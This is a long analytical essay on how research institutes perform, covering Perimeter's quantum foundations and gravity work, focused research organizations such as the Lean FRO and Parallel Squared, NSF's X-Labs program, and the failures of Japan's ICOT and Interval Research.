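Quantum theory usually predicts only the chances of each outcome. Some physicists have wondered whether every particle carries a hidden state that would explain the outcomes in a more ordinary way. In 2005 Robert Spekkens of Perimeter proposed a condition, called noncontextuality, that any sensible theory of this kind should meet. If no experiment can tell two procedures apart, the theory should relate them to the hidden states in the same way.

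Noncontextuality leads to a limit that an experiment can check:

- Take three measurements that each give 0 or 1. Choose them so that picking one at random and reading the result looks exactly like tossing a fair coin, whatever particle goes in.
- If noncontextuality holds, this must be a fair coin toss for every hidden state too. The chances of getting 1 in the three measurements must therefore average one half.
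- The three results cannot all be certain in advance, because three numbers that are each 0 or 1 average 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. At best, two are certain and the third is a toss-up.
- Even someone who knew the hidden state could therefore predict the result, on average, no more than $(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2})/3 = 5/6$ of the time.

Quantum theory allows a physicist to prepare particles that beat this limit. Taken together, the particles prepared for each measurement must look the same as those prepared for the other two, so that the preparation does not reveal which measurement they are for. In 2016 Michael Mazurek and Kevin Resch of IQC, with Spekkens and others, reported an experiment on the polarization of single photons. The results matched the predictions 99.7 percent of the time, far above the 83.3 percent limit.

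The experiment agreed with standard quantum theory, so it did not reveal new physics. It ruled out noncontextual explanations of the photons' behaviour, provided the team had tried enough measurements to know that the procedures were indistinguishable. Other theorists now use Spekkens's condition to identify tasks that quantum systems do better than classical systems.

This is probably Perimeter's best case under the deletion test, because few institutions were hiring in quantum foundations and the experimenters worked nearby. But the experimenters don't have to be nearby. According to the Perimeter Institute, a team led by Christine Muschik, who belongs to both Waterloo institutes, simulated a theory from particle physics in 2025 on a quantum computer in Innsbruck, Austria.

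### When does error correction help?

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are easily disturbed. Engineers can spread the information from one qubit over several and check them for errors, but the extra operations cause errors of their own. A computer is fault-tolerant if it keeps these errors under control as well.

Suppose a protected operation takes ten steps and fails only when two or more of them fail. If each step fails 1 percent of the time, the operation fails about 0.4 percent of the time, which is better than a single unprotected step. But if each step fails 5 percent of the time, the operation fails nearly 9 percent of the time, so the protection makes failure more likely.

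ISED says researchers affiliated with both Waterloo institutes developed a criterion for deciding when an experiment has demonstrated fault tolerance. Daniel Gottesman, then at Perimeter, published such a criterion in 2016. He proposed that, for every circuit in a chosen set, the protected version should make fewer errors than the unprotected one, counting errors in preparation and readout. Under this test, a team could not claim success by choosing one favourable circuit.

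The best evidence of a criterion's value is whether experimenters use it, since no experiment can prove it true or false. In 2019 Robin Harper and Steven Flammia tested a small code of the kind Gottesman had recommended on an IBM machine. They found fewer errors with the code than without it, after discarding the runs in which it had detected an error. ISED still saw no fully convincing demonstration in 2021. Google researchers reported in 2024 that they could store information more reliably by using more qubits, but storage is only part of a computation.

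### Quantum gravity lacks a decisive experiment

Existing instruments could test some of Perimeter's predictions. A faculty biography from the Perimeter Institute describes work on black holes that could reveal unknown particles. If particles with a suitably low mass exist, they should form a cloud around a spinning black hole, slow its spin and emit gravitational waves that a detector such as LIGO in the United States could pick up. Nobody has seen such a signal. Observations could also count against the idea, because a black hole that still spins fast after a long time is evidence against particles in a certain range of masses.

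Theories of quantum gravity are much harder to test. General relativity describes gravity as the smooth curving of space and time, and physicists do not know how to reconcile this fully with quantum theory. String theorists propose that particles are tiny vibrating strings, while loop quantum gravity treats space as made of separate small units. Perimeter has employed researchers who work on each theory. The differences between the theories should become plain at energies around $10^{19}$ gigaelectronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about $10^4$, roughly a million billion times too low.

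Astronomers have run one relevant test. Some researchers in quantum gravity, including Lee Smolin of Perimeter, had explored the idea that very high-energy light might travel at a slightly different speed. The difference would be tiny but would add up over billions of years. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a gamma-ray burst from about 7 billion light-years away. The simplest version of the idea predicted that the burst's most energetic photon would arrive about a second late. It arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, and the Fermi team ruled out a delay of the expected size. But neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity clearly requires such a delay, so the result didn't rule out either theory.

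A theorist in this field can therefore spend a whole career publishing well and winning prizes without learning whether the central idea is right, and Perimeter's evaluators had no way to find out either.

### Do scientists need duties?

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton used a similar design seventy years earlier. The owners of a department store founded it with a gift in 1930, and Albert Einstein arrived in 1933. Its small permanent faculty and many visitors had almost no duties, and it had no degree students.

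The physicist Richard Feynman, who had been a graduate student in Princeton at the time, thought this was bad for people. He wrote in his memoirs that everyone runs out of ideas now and then, and that a university professor can still teach and feel useful, while someone with nothing else to do feels guilty and gets stuck. He also blamed the fact that they had no students asking questions and no contact with "the experimental guys".

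Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, said in a 1986 talk that the Institute for Advanced Study had "ruined more good scientists than any institution has created". He is often quoted alongside Feynman, but he gave a different explanation. He thought that famous people stop working on the small problems that grow into large ones.

Hamming compared scientists' work before and after they came to Princeton, which is unfair to the institute. Suppose every good physicist has a one-in-ten chance of a great result in any decade, wherever they work. If an institute hires only people who have just had a great result, about nine in ten of them will not have another in the next decade, even if the institute does them no harm. Einstein was already 54 when he arrived, and had spent years on the unified theory that he never completed.

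Hamming's point about fame has better evidence. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with similar contenders who did not win. The winners published less afterwards, and about half of the drop came from moving into unfamiliar subjects. Most of them still had ordinary university jobs, so a lack of duties does not explain the result.

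The Princeton institute's record contradicts the strongest form of the complaint. Chen Ning Yang had been there for seven years when he and Tsung-Dao Lee proposed in 1956 that some nuclear processes might distinguish left from right. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues confirmed this within months, and Yang and Lee won the Nobel Prize in 1957. But Feynman could have replied that Lee worked at Columbia University, where he could ask his colleague Wu about possible experiments.

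Perimeter has corrected much of what Feynman disliked, since its faculty supervise students and have experimenters nearby. But in KPMG's survey, 32 percent of researchers said they engaged with experimentalists, observers or scientific exchange partnerships, while 48 percent said they had done so before joining. The comparison is rough, because few people replied and "before" may cover many more years than "now", but it is the only one in the evaluations that bears directly on Feynman's complaint, and it is unfavorable to Perimeter.

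### Judging theory without a test

ISED recommended in 2021 that Perimeter develop ways to track its effect on experiments. Tracking this would be useful in strong gravity and quantum information, where people outside the theory group can use or test the work. Applying it to the whole institute would shift money away from quantum gravity, regardless of the quality of that research.

A funder can still ask quantum gravity researchers what observation would make them give up an idea, and whether they have derived that test from their theory or only suggested it. Reviewers can find mathematical errors without new observations. A method invented for quantum gravity may also help people who study materials or quantum computers, even if the original theory is wrong. As long as no experiment can distinguish between rival theories, it also makes sense to fund several of them and have supporters of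 each review the others' work. Groups that work on the theory of AI alignment, who may be studying systems that don't exist yet, could use the same kind of review.

Reviewers should also look at old work, not only the examples an institute chooses to show them. Perimeter has published 8,860 papers. A funder could pick fifty at random from those at least ten years old and ask physicists elsewhere what became of each idea.

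## What have focused research organizations delivered?

A focused research organization (FRO) promises to build one tool or dataset, so outsiders can at least check whether it exists and works, whereas Perimeter's physicists may wait decades to learn whether a theory is right. By late 2025 the first FROs had released several datasets and programs and demonstrated some promising instruments. Most claims about the importance of this work come from the FROs themselves or from the non-profit that launches them.

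### A start-up that gives its product away

Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who had both worked on tools for neuroscience, proposed FROs in a 2020 paper for the Day One Project, a science policy program in Washington. The following year Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research to find ideas, recruit founders and match them with donors. Convergent Research says it has since raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions.

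*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes an FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time employees, a budget of $20–50 million and a lifespan of three to seven years. An FRO pays experienced engineers and scientists to do work that may never produce a paper. Janelia's project teams operate in much the same way, but within a permanent institute.

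The founders must also plan what will happen to the product when the funding ends. Convergent labels the options by web domain, with ".org" for a permanent foundation, ".gov" for a public service and ".com" for a company. Some products need no new owner, because the FRO can publish a dataset or hand a method to a larger project.

### Which problems fit?

Convergent mostly chooses projects by elimination. It rules out work that a university laboratory could readily do, or that a start-up could do without giving up its purpose. Investors should pay for the start-up work, since they have far more money than science philanthropists. The remaining ideas must be specific enough for a team to plan the work and explain how other researchers would use the result.

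EvE Bio, for example, is mapping which approved drugs act on which human receptors, the proteins through which cells respond to chemicals. A doctoral student would get little credit for testing drug and receptor combinations that mostly do nothing. A drug company might run the tests but would have good reasons to keep the results secret. The task is also well defined, because the team can list the drugs and receptors and count the combinations left to test.

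*About Focused Research Organizations* also describes proposals that Convergent Research does not want. One is to hire twenty of the best researchers and let them pursue their own projects in the same building, which is close to the design of Perimeter. Another is to attack the most famous problem in a field directly. Convergent thinks unglamorous tools often do more good. It has also rejected three or four ideas because they seemed too dangerous.

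Scientists rarely propose good FROs unprompted, because they have little reason to spend weeks planning an organization that nobody has offered to fund. Convergent therefore interviews researchers, runs workshops and pays fellows to look for missing tools. Marblestone and colleagues, who want to launch more FROs, give an early estimate that 100 to 200 problems now fit the model. hhlee, who has built an FRO, warns in *Building Science Under Real Constraints* that the model suits only certain kinds of problem.

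Even a suitable idea needs a donor, because Convergent does not fund FROs itself. It develops a full proposal only after a potential funder shows interest. One donor can provide the core funding for a new FRO by giving $10 million or more. Which tools get built therefore depends partly on what wealthy people and foundations find exciting.

### What the first nine reported

Convergent published a list of nine FROs and their main results in the fall of 2025.

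| Organization | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | Grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from a genome; a tool for recording laboratory techniques |
| [C]Worthy | Measure how much carbon the ocean captures | Software and atlases on the efficiency of carbon removal methods |
| Dragonfly | Map faint ordinary matter and dark matter | A prototype telescope that has collected its first light |
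| E11 Bio | Make maps of brain circuits | Methods that combine microscopy, protein labels and machine learning |
| EvE Bio | Map how drugs act on the body | A public dataset, described as the largest of its kind |
| Forest Neurotech | Read and alter brain activity with ultrasound | First images of human brain activity from an ultrasound chip |
| IMPRINT | Trace past disease through immune cells | A statistical model of how one type of immune cell develops |
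| Lean FRO | Build tools for computer-checked mathematics | Use by leading mathematicians and AI companies |
| Parallel Squared | Measure proteins in single cells 100 times more cheaply | More than 27 times as many samples at once |

Some of these results are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can download a public dataset or program, but a prototype telescope or a new way of labelling neurons shows only that the FRO's own staff can make it work. Only the Lean FRO's entry names prominent outside users, and Marblestone and colleagues give no user counts like those Janelia kept for its sensors.

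### Twenty-seven samples at once

Cells in the same tissue can contain quite different proteins, so biologists want to examine thousands of cells one at a time. They usually do this with a mass spectrometer, which identifies protein fragments by their weight. Each run takes a fixed amount of machine time, and the simplest method measures one sample per run.

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) grew out of Nikolai Slavov's laboratory at Northeastern University, which published a method for measuring three samples together in 2022. PTI raised the number in two ways:

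- The scientists attach a chemical tag to the protein fragments from each sample. They have nine tags of slightly different weights, so they can mix nine samples and still tell which sample a fragment came from.
- They feed three of these mixtures into the machine at staggered times during the same run. Software separates the mixtures by when each fragment arrives.

Nine tags and three starting times give 27 samples per run. Marblestone and colleagues report a gain of more than 27-fold and say measurement quality has also improved.

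The 27-fold figure compares PTI's method with running one sample at a time. Laboratories could already buy tags that combine 18 samples, although these use a different kind of measurement that tends to understate differences between samples. A laboratory that already used those tags would gain much less.

Analyzing 27 samples in one run splits the machine cost among them but doesn't reduce the cost of preparing each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* therefore overstates the saving when it reports a 27-fold increase in samples as a 27-fold reduction in the cost of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Suppose a run costs $100 in machine time and each sample costs $20 to prepare. A sample run alone costs $120, while each of 27 samples sharing a run costs about $24, or a fifth as much. To reach its goal of a 100-fold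 reduction, PTI will have to make preparation cheaper as well.

PTI probably deserves more credit for extending the method than for inventing it. Slavov's university laboratory already had the basic idea and might well have gone beyond three samples without PTI. But making a matched set of tags and writing software to tell 27 samples apart takes chemists and programmers, and a university group would have struggled to keep them on one method for years. The most useful confirmation would be other laboratories getting the same gain with their own machines and samples.

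### What did the Lean FRO add to Lean?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, a user might write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$ and give $m+n$ as half of the sum. Lean then checks that $2m+2n=2(m+n)$. A small central program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Readers can trust a proof of 10,000 lines without reading it, as long as the theorem matches what its author meant.

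Lean's proof checking is useful for AI systems, which can write convincing proofs that are wrong. A system can attempt the same problem thousands of times, keep the proofs that Lean accepts and train on them. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. A separate DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians from outside the company marked the answers.

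Marblestone and colleagues write that the Lean FRO helped DeepMind reach that result and enabled Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to reach gold-medal standard in 2025. The scores are well documented, but the FRO's contribution to them is much harder to establish because Lean was already ten years old when the FRO began.

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In 2017, volunteers started Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and by mid-2023 they had converted about a million lines of it to the latest version, Lean 4. The FRO opened at about that time, only a year before AlphaProof's success, so most of the language and library that DeepMind used predated the FRO.

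The FRO's main contribution was a paid team to work on Lean full time. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, who had designed Lean 4 together, set it up. Its staff release a new version about once a month, and they have made Lean respond faster when someone edits a long file. They also built a public catalogue of Lean software and wrote much of the documentation. Much of their other work is automating steps that mathematicians find too obvious to write out. For instance, a tool called omega can prove that a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5 must be 4.

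Lean would almost certainly have survived without the FRO. When Microsoft's developers stopped work on Lean 3 to write its successor, volunteers maintained the old version for years. But volunteer mathematicians usually prefer writing mathematics to repairing a compiler, and AI companies might have paid for improvements and kept them private. The FRO probably made Lean faster and easier to use than it would otherwise be, and may have kept mathematicians and companies working on the same version.

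Olympiad medals are a poor measure of Lean's benefit, because in 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, which human graders could read in a few hours. Lean matters more for proofs too long for anyone to check by hand and for showing that software does what its designers intended.

### What the first four years taught Convergent

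The founders worried at first that good scientists would not join. An FRO offers neither a professor's job security nor a start-up's shares, and its staff give up much of their freedom to choose problems. Marblestone and colleagues report that recruitment has gone well, even among university department heads, though technology companies still outbid FROs for some highly paid specialists.

Milestones caused more trouble. Convergent had modeled them on those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military funder that writes numerical targets into its contracts. The teams found that they could not predict years in advance which targets would matter, and that they learned most from failed experiments. Convergent now asks each FRO for a fixed long-term aim, intermediate goals that can change, and short-term plans that the team revises several times a year. It also sets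 points at which a team must decide whether the project still makes sense. Convergent's website still promises milestones set in advance, which suggests that the site has not been updated to match the new practice.

Flexible goals are sensible for the team but make the FRO harder to judge. Suppose a team promises a 100-fold cost reduction, reaches 20-fold, then changes its goal to better image quality. It may have learned something important about what users need, or it may have changed the goal because it failed to meet the first one. A donor can tell the difference more easily if the team keeps a dated record of every change and the reason for it.

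Scientists also needed help with management. Graduate schools rarely teach anyone to run a fast-growing team, and some founders found it hard to make big decisions quickly or to release a product before it seemed perfect. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. It also sits on the FROs' boards and deals with their funders, so FROs depend on a permanent organization even though they look like independent start-ups.

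Convergent also learned that other scientists would not adopt a tool just because it had worked once. It now gives each FRO a committee of experts to help it find users, and it encourages partnerships. The ocean team [C]Worthy, for example, worked with the established non-profit CarbonPlan to package and distribute its models. Janelia had reached much the same conclusion when it set up its project teams. The two organizations had different funding and terms, so the problem is more likely to be a general one.

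### When the leaders leave to start a company

Forest Neurotech, an FRO founded in 2023, uses ultrasound to track brain activity by detecting increased blood flow around active neurons. Forest saved months of work by using a chip from Butterfly Network instead of designing its own.

In January 2026 a new company, Merge Labs, announced that it would build devices to connect brains and computers. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo among the co-founders, along with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who took part in a personal capacity. Norman and Aflalo had also co-founded Forest, where Norman had been chief executive.

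This could be a good result for Forest's donors. A brain device needs clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, which can easily cost more than an FRO's entire budget. A company can raise that money, and Convergent had always listed forming one as a possible exit. Convergent also promises that universities and non-profits will still be able to use an FRO's inventions for research for free, whatever happens commercially.

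Donors paid for a public tool, but a free research licence does not help a hospital that cannot buy or build the device. Merge also has broader aims than Forest, since OpenAI describes it as combining biology, devices and AI. If the people who know a project best leave for a company with different plans, the non-profit keeps its patents and data but has to replace those people.

The case also exposes a weakness in the rule that work start-ups can do should be left to them. Investors who refused to fund a project in 2023 may be willing to in 2026 because an FRO has removed much of the technical risk. Donors have then paid for the riskiest stage of what became a business. That may be money well spent, but they should decide in advance what the FRO must publish before its leaders can leave, and whether the non-profit will own part of any company that follows. Otherwise, a founder who hopes to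 start a company has a reason to choose the work investors will value most.

### Two new organizations in Britain

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, has tried a more competitive way of starting FROs. ARIA and Convergent invited proposals in subjects ARIA had already chosen, and received nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams then spent a six-month residency developing their plans with advice from Convergent.

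In April 2026 Convergent Research announced that two new FROs had come out of the residency. Meridial received an initial £14 million to build a microscope system that follows the connections between neurons in living animals over time. Echo Labs received an initial £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Britain already had one FRO, Bind Research, which studies proteins without a fixed shape and had won support from a different government program.

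The residency lets funders watch a team work before they commit millions of pounds. It also creates a record of teams that narrowly missed funding, which could be useful later.

### X-Labs are larger and have a different purpose

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced its $1.5 billion X-Labs program on May 14, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, presents it as a way to build on the early results of FROs. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, an earlier proposal for the program, included a category for focused non-profits that build tools, which is close to the definition of an FRO.

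In slides for applicants, NSF (2026) divides the funding into three phases. A team first gets up to $1.5 million and nine months to plan its work and organize itself. If NSF approves the plan, the lab receives $10–50 million a year for two to three years. After a second review, NSF can extend this for another two to three years. Before the large payments begin, the leading staff must be working for the lab full time, and the lab must control its own budget, hiring, research and patents.

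A lab that passes both reviews could therefore cost between $40 million and $300 million, so the whole $1.5 billion would pay for between five and about 37 labs. One year of the largest kind of X-Lab costs as much as an entire FRO, so even excellent results from a team of twenty would be weak evidence of how well the larger labs will work.

FROs and X-Labs are also meant to produce different things. An FRO's product is a public good, and several have released free datasets. NSF wants X-Labs to go beyond papers and datasets and create technology that private investors will want to develop. EvE Bio's drug map might not meet that goal. Forest's path to Merge Labs, though awkward for an FRO, comes closer.

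NSF seems to have avoided one of Convergent's early mistakes. Labs can renegotiate the milestones that trigger their payments, and NSF says it will reward major progress even if a lab misses some milestones.

No X-Lab had started work by the fall of 2026. In December 2025, NSF told applicants that it expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026 (Zhang, 2025, *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*). A later timetable for quantum technology, one of the first two topics, scheduled the planning phase for December 2026 and the first large payments for September 2027. NSF added three topics in September 2026, including AI for physical systems. In early December 2026, its program page listed five topics but no winning teams.

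Many scientists objected to how NSF might pay for X-Labs. Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* reported that the agency might cut other parts of its budget by as much as 30 percent to do so. The 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs, according to van Deelen's *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*. The Federation of American Scientists replies that the money comes from NSF's technology directorate, not from the directorates that fund ordinary research grants, and that X-Labs takes only about 2 percent of NSF's research budget. Scientists still had reason to be suspicious, because NSF made about 8,800 new research grants in fiscal year 2025, down from 11,000 the year before, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘*.

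Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, made a broader case against the program in the journal Science. As Pacheco-Torgal (2026) summarizes it, Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and too cautious, but warns that large independent institutes create hierarchies and patronage of their own. Under a grant system, scientists can move between employers and apply to several funders, and universities can train graduate students. The point about training applies strongly to FROs because they hire people whom universities have already trained, so a country could run a few dozen FROs but could not replace its universities with them.

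### It is too early to call the model proven

Marblestone and colleagues want an FRO to change a whole field, as DNA sequencing did when the cost of reading a million letters fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent over two decades. It may be too early to judge FROs by that standard, since the oldest began in 2021 and Janelia's tools were still hard to judge after twelve years. Lean is the most widely used product on Convergent's list, but work on it began ten years before its FRO did.

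The list also includes no failures. All nine organizations have something to report, but so would almost any team of twenty with tens of millions of dollars after a few years. If FROs take real risks, some should miss their goals, and it would help to know how many have and how much those FROs cost. Caleb Watney, who proposed X-Labs, told Zhang that the program is not a true experiment unless it can fail.

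Nobody has compared FROs with other uses of the money. A $35 million FRO costs about as much as HHMI would have spent on five of its university investigators over five years, at 2007 prices. Those investigators would probably have produced more discoveries and fewer finished tools, so the better choice depends on what the field lacks.

The British residency is one place to start that comparison. ARIA and Convergent considered five teams good enough to train and had launched two by April 2026. If the other three build much the same tools at a university or a company within a few years, the work did not require an FRO. If no other institution takes them on and nobody else builds the tools, that would support Convergent's claim that other institutions leave such work undone. Three teams are too few to settle the question, but Convergent and NSF could both track their rejected finalists in the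 same way at very little cost.

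## Why did some well-funded institutes miss their goals?

Japan's Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) had more than $400 million, good researchers and a shared site, but produced almost nothing that computer companies wanted. Interval Research, a private laboratory in Silicon Valley, closed after eight years without a commercial success. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) did some of the best computer research of the 1970s, but that work earned Xerox little, while other companies built large businesses on it.

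Critics have blamed rigid planning at ICOT, too much freedom at Interval and distance from head office at PARC. One way to check these explanations is to look for a successful institute with the same fault. If there is one, the fault alone cannot be enough to make an institute fail, although it may still do harm when combined with something else.

### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up ICOT in 1982 to run the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which a committee had planned over three years and more than a hundred meetings. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders. The planners wanted computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. They aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make at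 least 100 million logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

The ministry paid about 54 billion yen over eleven years, or $417 million at the exchange rate in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That is about $38 million a year, within the range that NSF now offers a single X-Lab. ICOT had 40 to 100 researchers at a time, most on loan from companies for about three years. In fiscal 1991, another 500 people worked on the project at subcontractors, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994).

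ICOT's leaders committed to logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Chie's grandparent, the computer searches for facts that satisfy the rule and finds Aiko. Prolog, the best-known logic language, normally does this one step at a time. But many of the steps are independent, so hundreds of processors could in principle try different rules at once. Logic programming therefore seemed to connect the planners' two goals, knowledge processing and parallel machines.

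Prolog turned out to be a poor language for controlling a parallel machine. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule, but an operating system cannot take back a page it has already printed. ICOT therefore designed a language called KL1, based on committed choice. As *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains, a program in this kind of language follows only the first rule whose opening test succeeds. ICOT's staff wrote a whole operating system in KL1, but they had given up Prolog's automatic search. To find a parent of Chie who lives in Kyoto, Prolog tries one parent and, if necessary, goes back and tries the other, while a KL1 programmer has to write that search by hand.

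David Warren, a Prolog pioneer at the University of Bristol, was one of several foreign researchers who evaluated the project in 1992. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, he called KL1 too low-level for most users. His own group was building a rival system that kept the search, so he was not a neutral judge. But KL1 did lack that search, which was one of the features that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning.

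### Ordinary computers caught up

When the project began, the fastest Prolog systems made about 40,000 inferences per second. ICOT's 64-processor machine made 5 million in 1988, and a 256-processor machine reached 200 million in 1992, according to *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"; Ueda, 2018), a talk by the designer of KL1's core. ICOT met its speed target, which Warren called "quite remarkable" given how slow Prolog had been at the start.

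Commercial processors had improved just as impressively. After the main project ended, ICOT's staff wrote KLIC, a program that translated KL1 into C, a common language, so it could run on ordinary workstations. Uchida reports that KLIC made 3.7 million inferences per second on a computer from the American manufacturer DEC. Each processor in ICOT's 256-processor machine made only about 0.8 million, even though ICOT had designed it for this work. The two measurements may not be fully comparable, and the DEC result came about a year later. But Warren had already written in 1992 that advanced commercial processors at least equalled ICOT's workstations.

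Bibel (1992) explained in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that by the time engineers finish a specialized machine, general-purpose machines may have improved enough to cancel its advantage. Suppose a specialized machine is four times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same year, and ordinary computers quadruple in speed every three years. If the specialized machine takes three years longer to build, it has no advantage when it starts running. Specialized machines also cost more because few customers share the cost of the design. ICOT, for example, made about 100 copies of its first workstation and 300 of its second.

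In June 1992 the Japanese government offered ICOT's software free to anyone, including foreigners, but the major programs ran only on ICOT's unwanted machines. MITI had to pay for two more years of work, at 1.3 billion yen a year, largely to move these programs to ordinary computers.

Special hardware has worked well elsewhere. D. E. Shaw Research, a private institute in New York, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically to simulate the motion of molecules. It started running in 2008 and was about 100 times as fast as general-purpose machines at these simulations, so it stayed ahead for years. The equations for molecular motion were also well established, so the engineers could build them into the chips. ICOT, by contrast, was still choosing its main language two years after the project began. Its hardware failed commercially because its speed advantage was too small to last and few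 people outside the project needed to run its language.

### Rigid plans and borrowed staff

Warren thought MITI had organized basic research as if it were industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware deliveries set in advance. He also thought ICOT was handicapped by being unable to hand-pick most of its staff. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, called a fixed project period "extremely counter-creative".

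But an earlier Japanese project, the VLSI Technology Research Association, also had a fixed term and borrowed staff, and people generally regard it as a success. For four years, ending in 1980, it brought researchers from five competing electronics companies into a joint laboratory to improve how computer chips were made. The companies already made chips and knew which problems they wanted to solve, whereas they had no comparable business in logic machines.

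Warren also judged ICOT's results to be on a par with those of three similar institutes in America and Europe that had more control over hiring. If he was right, the borrowed staff did not hold ICOT back much. Hervé Gallaire, who had run one of those institutes, defended ICOT's persistence. In *Report on FGCS Project*, he advised any new centre to stick to one type of technology, especially when little is known about it, because work on one problem then helps with others. But he was disappointed to see so little practical use of the results.

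The rigid plan was probably most harmful when combined with the bet on hardware. A computer designer who spends ten years on one processor risks a competitor making it obsolete, which a mathematician working on one theory doesn't have to worry about. A halfway review with the power to stop building machines might have saved a good deal of money while letting ICOT continue its research on logic programming.

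### ICOT's defenders

Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, complained in 1992 that critics who had called the project too reckless were now attacking it for missing its grand goals. His remark appears with a New York Times story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

Accounts of the project's goals conflict. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that MITI wanted to pay for basic research that would benefit the whole world, and never meant the project to make Japanese industry more competitive. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, a critic of logic programming, says MITI hoped to take over the computer industry and leapfrog IBM.

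Fuchi was already making this defence during the project. He told Creative Computing (1984) that a country did not need a national project for short-term benefits, because companies could handle those. But in the same interview he predicted that the real impact would be on personal computers, and this did not happen. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated the results highly as academic work but found that companies could not commercialize them within a few years.

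ICOT's supporters have a better case when they point to the people it trained. Tick, who had worked there as a visitor, argued in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign observers had overlooked its training of a generation of computer scientists. Engineers from rival companies worked together, published papers and met foreign researchers, which was unusual in Japanese companies at the time. Uchida counted about 30 people from the project who moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri et al., 1997) also found that a temporary institute with borrowed staff suited a country where researchers seldom changed employers. ICOT's engineers would have learned something at their companies too, but they would probably have learned less about research and made fewer outside contacts.

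Some of the research also lasted. A parallel theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, settled several open problems about quasigroups, which are tables where each symbol appears once in every row and column. Ueda traces several later programming languages to the research on committed choice. He quotes a letter from Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory, whose group still uses a language for large scientific computations that Foster describes as concurrent logic programming "in another guise". ICOT deserves only part of the credit, because researchers in Britain and Israel had designed languages of this kind before KL1.

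### Interval Research had no Xerox

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Interval Research in Palo Alto in 1992. David Liddle, who ran it, had worked at PARC and led the development of an early Xerox computer. They wanted to invent consumer technologies that would start new industries, and expected to wait five to ten years for results. Interval employed artists and film-makers alongside computer scientists. Startup Intros' *Interval Research Corporation*, an online company profile, puts Allen's investment at $100 million and the number of researchers at more than 150, but these figures are only approximate.

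Interval tried to sell its ideas through new companies. The best known was Purple Moon, which made computer games for girls. It went bankrupt, and the toy maker Mattel bought it for what Salon (2000) called a pittance. Carnelian, which worked on online publishing, had already closed, eliminating 21 jobs. A third company, ePlanet, raised $6 million from Interval and Intel to make networked toys but could not raise more. *A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down* (Markoff, 2000) reports that Allen closed the laboratory in April 2000, when it had 50 employees left.

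One possible explanation is that Interval had no parent company to use its inventions. Outsiders called it "PARC without a Xerox". Bell Labs had a telephone network that needed its inventions, but Interval had to find new customers for every idea. Interval blamed Purple Moon's failure on consolidation among the makers and sellers of CD-ROMs. That may be true, but such a change hurts a start-up with one product much more than a large company with many.

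The MRC laboratory in Cambridge succeeded even though nobody had promised to use its discoveries. Its scientists had secure funding and considerable freedom, and they published their work, so any biologist or drug company could take it up. Interval was extremely secretive, so outsiders had few chances to find a use for its research. Broad freedom was riskier at Interval because it had neither a parent company ready to use its inventions nor an open community of researchers who could build on them.

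Allen's interests had also changed. He had invested heavily in cable television, and in 1999 he redirected the laboratory toward cable and interactive media, Tech Monitor reported. Liddle gave up daily management at about the same time. Interval's researchers had no other source of support when Allen lost interest, eight years into work that he had expected to take up to ten. Such dependence does not have to end badly, since Janelia and Perimeter also relied heavily on one rich founder or funder and have lasted much longer.

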